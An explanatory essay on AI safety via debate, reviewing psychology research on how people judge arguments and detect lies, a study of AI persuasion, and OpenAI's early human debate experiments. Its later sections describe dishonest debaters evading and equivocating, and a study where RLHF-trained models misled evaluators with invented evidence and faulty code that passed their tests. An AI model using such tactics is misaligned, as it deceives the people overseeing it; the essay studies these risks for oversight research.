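Irving and Askell thought that a negative result with human debaters might be more trustworthy than a positive one, because a more capable AI system could presumably use any trick that worked for a person. But in their own failed debate, Irving lost because he didn't realise what the judge was thinking, and an AI debater might have realised. AI debaters also allow rules that can't be used with people. As Barnes told Filan, one can save a copy of an AI debater from earlier in the debate and question it later, without letting it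 know what has happened since. This can expose a debater who has quietly changed the meaning of a word. A failure is therefore most informative if the honest debater understood the judge and still lost, and if no AI-only rule would have helped.

Irving and Askell hoped that comparisons would transfer better than absolute results. Even if researchers couldn't show that a debate format is 90% accurate with future AI systems, they might show that it is more accurate than another format. A commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *OpenAI on why we need social scientists* doubted this too, arguing that AI systems will have different strengths from people, so the best format for human debaters may not be the best for AI.

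The cat-and-dog game supports the commenter's point. The rule that lets the judge demand many details in 15 seconds would probably work very well against human liars but might not work at all against AI ones. Comparisons made with people are more likely to hold for AIs when a rule works by helping the judge, for example by making a statement clearer, than by overloading a human liar.

There is more reason for optimism about the judges, because the people in the experiment can resemble the people who will do the job. As Irving and Askell write, "The algorithms may change; humans will not." AI developers also have more control than most social scientists, who want to know how people behave in everyday life. Developers can train judges, remove those who still judge poorly and avoid questions that people judge badly. But a judge's accuracy depends on the arguments they face, so an experiment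 with weak debaters may show only that people can resist weak arguments.

Avoiding difficult questions is a good option only if delay is safe. Irving and Askell acknowledged that a driver whose brakes have failed must choose left or right, but thought long-term decisions about AI would usually allow more time. Irving called this "a very strong assumption about the world" in his interview with the Future of Life Institute. Developers would also have to measure where judges go wrong to know which questions to avoid.

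### Whether only experiments by social scientists will do

The argument for experiments on human judges is strong because no theorem about an ideal judge can show how well real people judge. Theory can still reduce how much needs testing. Barnes told Filan that proofs could cover the structure of the game, so the remaining question would be whether a person who sees certain answers will decide correctly. Existing psychology can also help, though most of it was not designed for debaters who train to persuade a particular judge.

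Experiments with people cannot fully settle whether debate works, because they can only use questions that somebody has already answered. Irving and Askell established that such experiments are necessary for a well-supported claim that debate works, but not that they are sufficient.

Irving and Askell also meant their argument for using human debaters to be temporary. It depended on language models being too weak to debate, and they expected machines to take over once models could debate. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes a later research agenda in which AI systems debate and people moderate. This removes the problem of human debaters who lie badly, but the human judge may still be unable to tell who is right.

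The claim that this research needs social scientists requires a separate argument, since the need for experiments with people does not determine who should run them. Irving and Askell said that they lacked the background to specify all the experiments they needed, and Irving told the Future of Life Institute that nobody on the project had run human experiments of this kind. An experienced experimenter would probably have designed their two expert debates differently, keeping the question fixed while changing how much the judge could say. Machine learning researchers could learn to design such experiments, but working with people who already know how would be quicker and would avoid some mistakes. The experiments also need people who understand the AI proposal and, for a debate about quantum computing, people who understand that subject. This supports close collaboration, which Irving and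 Askell asked for, more than handing the work to social scientists.

It also matters which social scientists take part. Irving and Askell named fields including experimental psychology, cognitive science, economics and political science, but not anthropology or sociology. A self-described social scientist in *OpenAI on why we need social scientists* thought the proposal was closer to cognitive science. This person argued that moral judgements grow out of particular cultures and relationships that a short debate leaves out, and that an average across cultures might represent none of them. Irving and Askell had deliberately discussed one person's values because that was already hard enough.

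The objection is serious for moral debates but matters little for debates about physics, where the right answer does not depend on the judge's culture. If careful judges in two communities would still disagree about a moral question after hearing every argument, researchers cannot measure accuracy against a single right answer. They would first have to decide whose answer the AI system should learn, or whether it should report the disagreement instead.

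## How well people evaluate arguments

For decades before anyone proposed AI debate, psychologists ran experiments on how people judge arguments. Their results apply to AI debate only to the extent that the experiments resemble it. In a debate, the truth may be hard to demonstrate, a skilled opponent argues for a falsehood, and the judge knows less than either debater. The most encouraging results come from experiments with none of these features.

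### Judging other people's arguments

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's argumentative theory of reasoning gives debate some support. *Why do humans reason?* (2011) proposed that the function of reasoning is to devise and evaluate arguments meant to persuade, not to help a lone thinker reach better beliefs. This would explain why people mostly find arguments for their own side and settle for weak ones, since a listener will object if an argument isn't good enough. Listeners would be more demanding, because they need to protect themselves from bad information. If the theory is right, debate gives people the task they do better, because the machines produce the arguments and the person only evaluates them.

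Much of the evidence comes from the selection task, a puzzle that Peter Wason introduced in 1966. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the visible sides show E, K, 4 and 7. Participants are asked which cards they must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Many people choose E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, because an odd number behind the E or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, but nothing behind the 4 could break it.

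Moshman and Geil (1998), in *Collaborative Reasoning*, gave the task to 143 students. About 9% of those working alone solved it, but 15 of 20 groups of five or six did. At that individual rate, only about 40% of such groups would include someone who could solve it alone, so some groups probably found an answer that none of their members had started with. Later studies found smaller but still large gains, from 9% to 50% in one and from 20% to 63% in another.

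These groups were cooperating, unlike debaters. Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007), in *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?*, replaced the discussion with auctions in which participants had conflicting incentives. Participants learned as much about the selection task as people did in cooperating groups. This result is encouraging for debate, but Maciejovsky and Budescu attributed the learning partly to feedback from payoffs, which judges of unsettled questions would not get.

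Groups might also succeed by following whoever sounds surest. Trouche, Sander and Mercier tested this in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (2014). They gave 42 students in Paris three puzzles. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the student has to find the price of the ball. The right answer is 5 cents. The tempting answer is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. After each puzzle, the student read an earlier participant's justification for an answer, with no sign of how confident that person was. Students who had the wrong answer and read an argument for the right one switched in 18 of 40 cases. Students who had the right answer and read an argument for the wrong one switched in none of 35 cases.

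The next puzzle went to 215 people online. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes, because if Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, and if she isn't, Paul is looking at her. Most people say that there is no way to tell. Of 166 people who gave that answer, 65 changed their minds after reading an argument for the right one. None of the 19 who had understood the puzzle gave up the right answer. The argument's logic seems to have persuaded people, rather than its wording. When the experimenters altered the question so that the same argument no longer worked, it persuaded only 1 of the 26 people who had the right answer.

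In another version, everybody read one argument for each side, which is closer to a debate. All five people who had been right stayed right, and 21 of the 50 who had been wrong corrected themselves. That left 29 of 55 with the wrong answer, even though the right answer can be proved in one sentence.

Talking helped more. Trouche and colleagues had students in Switzerland solve the same puzzle alone and then in groups of three to five. In 11 of the 22 groups they analysed, at least one member had already found the answer. All 11 groups adopted it, including four whose most confident member had been wrong. People can rephrase an argument and answer each other's objections in a conversation, but not in a printed paragraph. This is a reason to let judges question the debaters, as OpenAI did in its second expert debate.

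Confidence has mattered more in other experiments. Trouche and colleagues describe a 1997 study by Zarnoth and Sniezek in which pairs solved easy mathematical problems. The pairs always chose the more confident person's answer when it was right, and still chose it in 7 of the 12 cases when it was wrong. On questions without a provable answer, such as numerical estimates, people are known to give confident opinions more weight. An AI debater can sound confident about anything, so judges who rely on confidence would be easy to mislead.

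Judges may be able to evaluate an argument without trusting its source. Mercier and Sperber (2019) reported, as a preliminary result, that people rated equally strong arguments about the same whether they highly trusted or highly distrusted the source. Debate requires roughly this ability, because the judge has no reason to trust either side.

None of these experiments included a skilled opponent trying to build the most convincing case for a wrong answer. The arguments for 10 cents came from people who believed them. The participants also had every fact they needed. The results therefore show only that many people can recognise a short proof, which is necessary for debate but far from sufficient.

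### How critical people really are

In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) compared how people treat their own arguments with how they treat other people's by tricking participants into judging their own arguments as someone else's. They had 237 people online solve five logic problems and explain their answers. Participants then saw each problem again, with an answer and explanation supposedly from somebody else, and could change their answers. For one problem, the experimenters presented the participant's own answer and explanation as the other person's, and a different answer as the participant's own.

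Among those who did not notice, 56% rejected the argument they had written a few minutes earlier. They rejected 66% of their arguments for invalid answers and 41% of those for valid answers. In a second experiment with 174 people, the overall rejection rate was similar, at 58%.

This supports the claim that people examine others' arguments more critically than their own, but the participants often judged those arguments wrongly. In the swapped problem, they had to choose between a valid answer and an invalid one, as in a debate with two options, and 62% ended up with the valid one, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Of the people who saw their own valid argument, 41% rejected it in favour of a wrong answer that they had never given but thought was theirs.

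However, Trouche and colleagues left out of the main analysis the roughly half of participants who said afterwards that they had noticed the swap. Participants who had solved the problem correctly were more likely to notice. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* raised the possibility that the remaining participants were not paying much attention. If so, the 62% may be too low for attentive judges, but the study is also weaker evidence for the theory.

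The theory also predicts that people will be less careful when they already agree with a conclusion. A judge with an opinion may therefore examine the opposing debater's case closely and accept the other's with little scrutiny. The opposing debater's criticism can make up for this only if the judge takes it seriously.

### The effect of what the judge already believes

Belief bias is the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the Conflict Between Logic and Belief in Syllogistic Reasoning*, studied it with arguments like this one:

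- No addictive things are inexpensive.
- Some cigarettes are inexpensive.
- Therefore, some addictive things are not cigarettes.

The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow. Imagine that expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things in the world. Both premises could still be true, and the conclusion would be false. The experimenters asked students to accept a conclusion only if it followed from the premises, and the students accepted these proportions:

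| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid argument | 71% | 10% |

Students accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions more often than valid arguments with unbelievable ones. Validity raised acceptance by 46 percentage points when the conclusion was unbelievable, but by only 18 points when it was believable. Later researchers have disputed whether believable conclusions make people worse at telling valid from invalid arguments, or only more willing to accept an argument.

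As in debate, a wrong argument in this task can look good, but nobody was there to point out the flaw. An honest debater could have described the world with only expensive cigarettes, and the bat-and-ball experiments suggest this would have convinced some people. Belief bias is therefore most worrying where no such short demonstration exists.

Political arguments are a harder case. Deans-Browne and Singmann (2026), in *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, asked people to rate how true eight political claims were, such as that abortion should be legal, and how good one argument about each topic was. The good arguments gave strong evidence, while the bad ones restated the claim or appealed to authority, popularity or tradition. People rated good arguments higher than bad ones, but they also preferred arguments they agreed with. According to Hedrih (2025),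 in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*, the effect of agreement was about three times as large as the effect of argument quality. It did not seem to matter whether people stated their beliefs before or after reading the arguments.

In a third experiment, some arguments contradicted themselves by giving evidence for the conclusion, then evidence against it, then more evidence for it. The left-leaning and right-leaning versions used essentially the same sentences in a different order, with opposite conclusions. Participants on the left and right each gave a higher rating to the version that matched their own politics.

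The result has held up in further studies, though mostly by the same group. *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority* (Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues, 2024) found the effect again among 152 Americans. *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation* (Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues, 2026) found it in two experiments on immigration with 840 British adults. Deans-Browne and colleagues also cite older support from other researchers. Stanovich and West (1997) found that beliefs predicted people's ratings more strongly than the quality of the arguments did, and Thompson and Evans (2012) replicated the finding.

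One of these studies is detailed enough to estimate how the effect could influence a debate. In *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments Cannot Explain Belief-Driven Argument Evaluation* (Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues, 2025), 112 people rated good and self-contradictory arguments from 1 to 6. Good arguments scored 0.68 points higher on average than self-contradictory ones. Each step up the seven-point belief scale added about 0.20 points to an argument's rating, or 1.2 points from one end to the other.

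Suppose a judge compares a self-contradictory argument for a claim with a good argument against it. If the judge is one step from neutral in favour of the claim, that belief raises the first argument's rating by 0.20 points and lowers the second's by 0.20, a total shift of 0.40. The good argument is still rated higher. At two steps from neutral the shift is 0.80, and the self-contradictory argument is rated higher. This is only a rough estimate, because it assumes that a judge who believes a claim disbelieves its opposite to the same degree. But it suggests that mild opinions might do little harm in debate while strong ones could decide the verdict.

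Researchers disagree about whether strong opinions also make it harder to tell good arguments from bad. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues found no sign of this. *Investigating the belief bias in everyday political reasoning* (Deans-Browne and Singmann, 2023) analysed ratings by a different method and found that people with stronger beliefs were better at telling the difference. If opinions only add a fixed advantage to one side, developers could choose judges without strong views or balance judges who lean in opposite directions, but balancing would help less if opinions interfered with the judgement itself.

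Using prior beliefs to evaluate an argument can be rational. If a stranger presents evidence that water boils at 50°C at sea level, a sensible listener doubts the evidence. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues cite a model by Hahn and Oaksford in which an ideal reasoner takes prior beliefs into account. A judge with accurate beliefs would be harder to fool, but debate is most useful on questions where the judge's beliefs may be wrong.

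Participants in all these studies rated single arguments without seeing a rebuttal. An opposing debater could have pointed out the contradiction in the middle of an argument, and people might then have rated it much lower. On the other hand, these arguments were only 75 words long, and nobody had written them to exploit a particular reader. The studies are a good reason to test debate on political and moral questions, but we can't predict from them how well debate would work.

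### Two advocates or one investigator

Courts have used something like debate for centuries. In an adversarial hearing, each side presents its own case to the judge or jury, while in an inquisitorial one, the judge or another neutral official gathers and presents all the evidence. The psychologist John Thibaut and the legal scholar Laurens Walker began comparing the two experimentally in the early 1970s.

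Thibaut, Walker and Lind (1972), in *Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decisionmaking*, had students judge a simulated assault case in which the defendant claimed self-defence. Some students first read about other cases that led them to expect guilt. The students then heard the same evidence, either from one person presenting both sides or from two people presenting one side each. The expectation of guilt had less influence when two people presented the evidence.

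This is probably the closest precedent in the older literature for the hope that debate can correct a judge's bias. As in debate, the judges knew only what the presenters told them. But the presenters worked from a fixed set of facts and couldn't invent any. The experiment had also created the bias a few minutes earlier, which may make it much easier to overcome than a political belief held for years. And there was no correct verdict to measure accuracy against.

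The adversarial method did less well when the presenters also had to find the evidence. Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, had law students buy facts about a case. Advocates whose early facts went against their client kept looking longer than neutral investigators did, so the evidence that reached the judge made the weaker side look stronger than it was. A debate that gives both sides the same number of words has a similar weakness, because a judge may assume that equally long cases are equally good.

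In *An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial Versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes*, Block, Parker and colleagues (2000) found that the adversarial method was better at uncovering a hidden fact when one side knew it and the other had some clue to it, while the inquisitorial method was better when only one side knew. AI debaters that are copies of the same system would normally know the same things, which favours debate. Obfuscated arguments would still be difficult, because even the honest debater cannot find the flaw.

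Thibaut and Walker's experiments are best known for showing that people often consider adversarial hearings fairer, sometimes even when they lose. In *A Theory of Procedure* (1978), they argued that disputes about conflicting interests need an adversarial procedure, but that a neutral decision-maker should control the evidence when the aim is to establish facts. This is an argument against debate for factual questions, but it assumes that a competent neutral investigator is available, which may not be true in scalable oversight.

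### What training achieves

The best evidence that brief training improves judgement comes from forecasting. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* cites the finding that short training in probability still helped people one to two years later. In *Developing Expert Political Judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) reported on four years of tournaments in which volunteers estimated the chances of world events. The organisers randomly assigned some volunteers to less than an hour of training, which taught them, for instance, to start from how often similar events had happened before. Trained forecasters had error scores 6% to 11% lower than untrained ones.

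That is a good result for one hour, but a modest improvement for a debate judge. Unlike a forecaster, a judge faces opponents who look for the mistakes the judge still makes.

Argument mapping takes much longer to learn. Students draw an argument as a diagram, with the conclusion at the top and lines from each reason or objection to the claim it bears on. *Improving Analytical Reasoning and Argument Understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) found that university students who practised this for a semester improved more than comparison students on logical reasoning questions from the American law school entrance exam. The students were not randomly assigned, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, the skill fits debate well, because a map shows which objections remain unanswered and which claims the conclusion depends on. Mapping would help less with a false claim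 that fits neatly into the diagram.

Attempts to reduce bias have had mixed results, depending on what people learn to do. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the Opposite*, had people with strong views on the death penalty evaluate studies of whether it deters murder. Asking them to be as fair and objective as possible had little effect. Asking them whether they would have judged a study the same way if its result had favoured the other side made their evaluations much less biased. In debate, the opponent can raise that question when it matters, so the format might reduce some of this bias without training. But people might not respond as well to an opponent who wants to win as they do to a neutral instruction.

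Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, found that a single training session with a video or a computer game reduced several common biases, and that some of the improvement lasted at least two months. The tests used the same kinds of problems as the training. A debate judge, however, would need to apply the skill to arguments from an AI system that looks for weaknesses the training did not address.

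Practice in argument also carries over to new problems to some extent. After the group discussions about Paul, Linda and Patrick, Trouche and colleagues gave each student two new problems, one with the same structure and one where the right answer really was that nobody can tell. Of the 87 students, 39% solved both, compared with the 22% who had solved the original puzzle alone. But 63% had been in groups that reached the right answer, so many had accepted it without learning to work it out themselves. *Natural born arguers*, a review of how to teach reasoning, recommends exposing students to as many arguments as possible against their own positions.

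Judges who are familiar with logic may still accept invalid arguments that look valid. In *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics?* (2025), people judged how believable conclusions were, before and after training in deduction. They favoured arguments with surface features associated with validity, even when the arguments had no valid logical structure. This effect was about three quarters as large as the effect of validity in real logical arguments. A debater could learn to add those features to a false argument.

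## How well people detect deception and resist skilled persuaders

Most experiments on how people evaluate arguments don't include anyone who is lying, but in a debate at least one side usually defends a false answer. Other research has measured how well people spot lies and how much a skilled speaker can change their minds. The results are discouraging for a judge who hears only one speaker, but less discouraging for a judge who also hears an opponent.

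### Lies and truths from strangers

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined 206 reports of experiments in which 24,483 people judged statements by 4,435 others. In a typical experiment, about 40 judges each heard 16 strangers speak for just under a minute and decided immediately who was lying. Usually half the statements were lies, and the judges were right 54% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

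Bond and DePaulo found that people recognised 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies, because they tended to believe what they heard. Accuracy therefore depended on how common lies were, and they estimated that people would be right about 60% of the time where almost everybody was honest and about 48% of the time where almost everybody lied. A supervisor who relied on a sense of whether an AI system was being honest would do worst with the systems that lied most.

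After allowing for chance, accuracy at detecting deception varied little between experiments, with a standard deviation of 4.5 percentage points. Police officers, judges, psychiatrists and other presumed experts did no better than other people who judged the same statements.

According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, Bond and DePaulo analysed 142 studies with 19,801 judges and concluded that people differ very little in how well they detect lies. That would make it harder to find "superjudges", at least if they need to sense dishonesty. The psychologists Maureen O'Sullivan and Paul Ekman disagreed with Bond and DePaulo, having found a few therapists who were good at spotting lies about feelings and police officers who were good at spotting lies about crimes. Even if they are right, such skills may not carry over to lies about physics or medicine.

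### Trusting listeners and weak cues

The communication researcher Timothy Levine uses truth-default theory to explain why people tend to believe others. People presume that a speaker is honest because the possibility of a lie doesn't occur to them, or because they lack enough evidence of one. This works well as long as most speakers are honest. The theory predicts that people will judge honesty more accurately when a larger share of the statements they hear are true.

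A debate judge has less reason to trust by default, since two opposing answers can't both be right. But removing the bias toward trust wouldn't help much, because lies and truths look so similar. In Bond and DePaulo's figures, truths seem more honest than lies by only about a quarter of a standard deviation. Under the usual assumptions of signal detection theory, an unbiased judge would be right about 55% of the time on single statements and about 57% of the time when choosing between a truth and a lie.

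In *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, Hartwig and Bond (2011) tested whether people miss lies because they look for the wrong signs or because there are few good signs to find. In surveys, people most often say that liars avoid eye contact, which isn't a reliable sign of lying. But eye contact was only weakly related to whom people actually judged to be lying. They were much more likely to suspect speakers who seemed incompetent or ambivalent. The signs that influenced their judgements were mostly ones that real liars did show, but only weakly.

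Hartwig and Bond expressed this as a product of three correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one:

accuracy = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93 = 0.21

The 0.36 measures how well a speaker's behaviour predicts whether they are lying. The 0.63 measures how well the same behaviour predicts the judge's verdict, and the 0.93 measures how closely the two predictions agree. For judgements of many other things, such as a diagnosis or a student's ability, the first measure averages about 0.80.

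### Training the judge or questioning the speaker

The formula gives a rough limit on what training can do. If judges learned to weigh every cue correctly, the 0.93 would become 1 and accuracy would rise only from 0.21 to 0.23. The 0.93 may be too high, because it assumes that the variation in lying that the measured cues don't explain is unrelated to the variation in verdicts that they don't explain. Under the less favourable assumptions that Hartwig and Bond considered, perfect weighting would still raise accuracy only to about 0.27. But if lies were as easy to predict from behaviour as the other things people judge, accuracy would reach about 0.47 even if judges didn't improve.

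Hartwig and Bond therefore concluded that making liars and truth-tellers behave more differently would help more than teaching people what to look for. Interviewers can do this by holding back evidence at first. Suppose a camera has recorded a suspect in a shop. If the interviewer mentions the recording first, a guilty suspect can invent an innocent reason for being there. If the interviewer first asks where the suspect was, a guilty suspect may deny having been in the shop, which an innocent person has less reason to do. The recording would contradict that denial, so the interviewer would not need to interpret the suspect's manner.

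Bond and DePaulo cite a study in which people described how they had discovered a lie outside the laboratory. They rarely mentioned the liar's behaviour at the time. More often, they found out days, weeks or months later, from physical evidence or other people. The 54% figure, by contrast, applies to judges who had no time to investigate and nobody to ask.

The judge in a debate usually doesn't have evidence to hold back, because the method is meant for questions on which the debaters know more than the judge. The opposing debater would have to find the contradiction, and cross-examination gives it a way to do so. Letting the judge talk to the debaters could have a disadvantage, because in the experiments that Bond and DePaulo combined, people were more inclined than observers to believe somebody they were talking to, and they were no better at detecting lies.

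### Judging from a transcript

Judges of a written debate can't see or hear the debaters, which helps meet Irving and Askell's requirement that debaters have no "tells". Losing these cues probably makes judges little worse at detecting lies. Bond and DePaulo found that people reading transcripts detected lies about as well as people who heard the speaker, whether or not they also saw them, and better than people who watched without sound.

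But those transcripts recorded human liars, who tend to give fewer details and less plausible accounts. People use these clues but rely too heavily on detail. In Hartwig and Bond's data, the number of details correlated at −0.20 with lying and −0.37 with being judged a liar. An AI system can easily invent details, so a judge who trusts detailed answers would be easy to fool.

A judge in a debate has to rely mainly on whether each side's account is consistent and whether its checkable claims are true. The opponent can point out contradictions and false claims during the debate, whereas in everyday life it may take weeks for someone to expose a lie. However, a dishonest debater can also accuse an honest one of lying. Unless the accusation leads to something the judge can verify, such as a quotation or a step of arithmetic, the judge has to compare two claims from speakers whose honesty they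 can't assess.

### AI against skilled human persuaders

A persuasive speaker can also mislead a judge without telling a detectable lie. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a June 2026 preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and several universities, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI persuaders with people chosen for their skill. They ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations.

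In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. They didn't know whether they were talking to a human or an AI. Conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

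The elite debaters, four of them world champions, helped choose the proposals and had about eight paid hours to prepare. Before the second experiment, many of them spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that showed how well each of their conversations had worked and what the AI would have said instead. The next table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved participants, compared with the control group, and how many more points the AI moved them.

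| Human persuaders | Change in agreement | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of the debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Talking to professional canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

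The AI's main advantage seems to have been how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut the number of factual claims it made in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Groups of human and AI persuaders that made more claims changed more minds. But the limit changed length, speed and the number of claims together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

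Participants didn't seem to notice which claims were false. How strongly they felt that a speaker had lied or made things up correlated only weakly (0.05) with the share of the speaker's claims that an automated fact-checker found inaccurate. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. Some AI models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less so. Persuasive AI therefore needn't be inaccurate, but training a system only to persuade such an audience would do little to discourage false claims.

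These results don't show that AI would mislead debate judges. The proposals were matters of opinion, so a participant who changed their mind had not necessarily moved away from the truth. Nobody argued the other side, whereas in a debate the honest side would also be an AI system and could make just as many claims. When participants answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. That is less reassuring for debate, because a judge usually decides straight after reading the arguments.

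The findings suggest limiting how much debaters can write. Even with equal limits, a dishonest debater may be able to make a false claim in one sentence that takes a paragraph to refute. The original debate rules address this by letting the honest side refute one bad argument and ignore the rest. This works only if judges treat that one refutation as decisive. Judges impressed by the number of claims may instead favour the side with more left unanswered.

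### Models trained on human approval

The AI systems in these experiments had instructions to persuade. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* tested whether training models for human approval could teach them to mislead people without such instructions. The study included programming tasks and also had 35 people check answers to questions about long texts. Each person saw a model's answer and its argument for that answer, had three minutes to consult the text, and earned more for a correct verdict.

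The experimenters trained the model in two ways, once with a reward model based on people's judgements of similar arguments and once with one based on general preferences between chatbot answers. Neither method made the model's answers much more accurate. But on questions the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of its answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65% with the first reward model and from 47% to 70% with the second.

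Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. The programming model learned to write faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own tests and were harder to read. Training therefore made it less effective to look for contradictions and test the result, two of the checks that a judge who can't observe a speaker's manner would rely on.

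Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since challenged this evidence in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They examined the study's code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and especially easy to exploit. They think these bugs may explain much of the result. When they fixed the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claim. They did not dispute that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people.

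The reported increases are therefore not a reliable estimate of what ordinary RLHF does. If the problems were confined to the training, the evaluators' verdicts still provide some evidence about people. The evaluators had the text in front of them and still accepted most of the wrong answers the model argued for. The texts were several thousand words long, too long to read carefully in three minutes. An opponent could have shown the evaluators which passage to check.

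## The first human experiments, at OpenAI and Ought

In 2019 a team at OpenAI began testing whether an honest opponent protects a judge from a persuasive falsehood. Its main researchers were Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Geoffrey Irving. They used people as debaters and other people as judges, much as *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* had proposed. They found several ways for a dishonest debater to win, including one that better judges cannot prevent. Meanwhile, the research organisation Ought was testing whether people could evaluate an argument if each of them saw only one step of it.

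### Physics questions for judges who don't know physics

Barnes and colleagues compared an AI system to a physicist who answers questions and gets paid according to how good the answers look to a layperson. Such a physicist has little reason to be careful or even right. If the team could find debate rules that rewarded a human expert for honesty, the same rules might work for training an AI system.

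They first planned a fairly conventional experiment. Debaters would take turns writing statements of up to 350 characters, and many workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, would read the transcripts and pick a winner. The team would compare the workers' accuracy with judges' accuracy before reading anything and after reading a single explanation of either the right or the wrong answer. The second comparison is close to what later researchers called consultancy.

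The workers rushed, so the team soon replaced them with clever, motivated judges who could talk to the debaters. The debates still didn't work reliably, even when a judge spent about an hour on one. Instead of making statistical comparisons, the team then aimed for judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most 10 minutes with the debate, and for everyone involved to feel that lying was a real handicap. Debate needs honesty to have a systematic advantage, which a small improvement over a baseline would not have shown. The new target was also quicker to test, since a few clear failures are enough to show that a set of rules falls short.

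Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that take understanding more than calculation. One asks whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. (It stays the same. Floating ice displaces its own weight in water, and the air adds almost no weight.) The team wanted questions that attentive judges often got wrong, that debaters reliably got right, and that no single argument settled. These were hard to find. The team dropped a question about slinkies because videos showed what happened but nobody on the team could explain why. Other questions looked fine until somebody tried to argue for the wrong answer and found a reasonable case for it.

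The team repeatedly ran debates, described whatever went wrong as precisely as they could, and changed the rules. They planned to try to break any set of rules that seemed to work, using harder questions, outside testers and perhaps a bounty. At the end of 2019, they were still finding failures too easily to begin that stage.

Barnes and colleagues did most of the testing internally and reported no accuracy figures. Such a design can show that a dishonest strategy exists, since one clear example is enough, but not how often the strategy succeeds or whether a new rule makes it succeed less often.

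### Evasion and ambiguity

In OpenAI's free-text debates, dishonest debaters caused problems from the start by evading questions. One honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same even if the density of the ice varied. The dishonest debater didn't want to answer, so they pretended not to understand and asked a question of their own. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered.

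The team responded by dividing debates into rounds. Each side supported its position with two to four claims in no more than 250 characters, then objected to the other side's claims. A debater could concede an objection or challenge it. The next round covered only one of the challenged objections, and whoever won the last round won the debate. To make the test harder, the team let the dishonest debater choose which objection to pursue.

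This made evasion harder but exposed a problem with ambiguity. In one debate about an iceberg with an air pocket, the liar argued roughly as follows:

1. When the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water.
2. If the iceberg displaces more water, the water spills over.

"The iceberg" can mean the ice alone or the ice and the air pocket together. The ice alone displaces more water once the air has gone, but the air pocket no longer displaces any, so nothing spills over. If the iceberg includes the air, an increase in displacement would make the water spill over, but there is no increase. The liar switched between the two meanings, using the ice alone when the honest debater attacked the first step and the ice and air together when the honest debater attacked the second.

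The honest debater could point out the switch, but this was hard to do in 250 characters when the judge was already confused about displacement, and it didn't work reliably. Judges couldn't simply punish vagueness either, because honest debaters also had to be vague in so little space. The problem is likely to recur with other subjects, because debate makes a hard question easier to judge by narrowing it to a small part, and that part loses the context that would have made the meaning of its words clear.

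### Questioning an earlier copy

The team's remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater questions a copy of the opponent saved just after the opponent made a claim. The copy has no information about the later dispute, so it can't interpret the claim to suit it. The debater can ask several times and show the judge one of the answers.

In a simplified example, a liar claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The liar argues that there are three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". If the second range excludes 5, it contains only one prime, so the claim about it is false. If it includes 5, both claims are true, but they count 5 twice, so the total is still four. Once the copy has said which range it means, the honest debater knows which error to point out. If the copy gives different answers at different times, the honest debater can show the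 judge the contradiction.

Cross-examination also makes debate more powerful in theory. With ideal debaters, it expands the class of problems that debate can solve from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose shortest proofs may be exponentially long.

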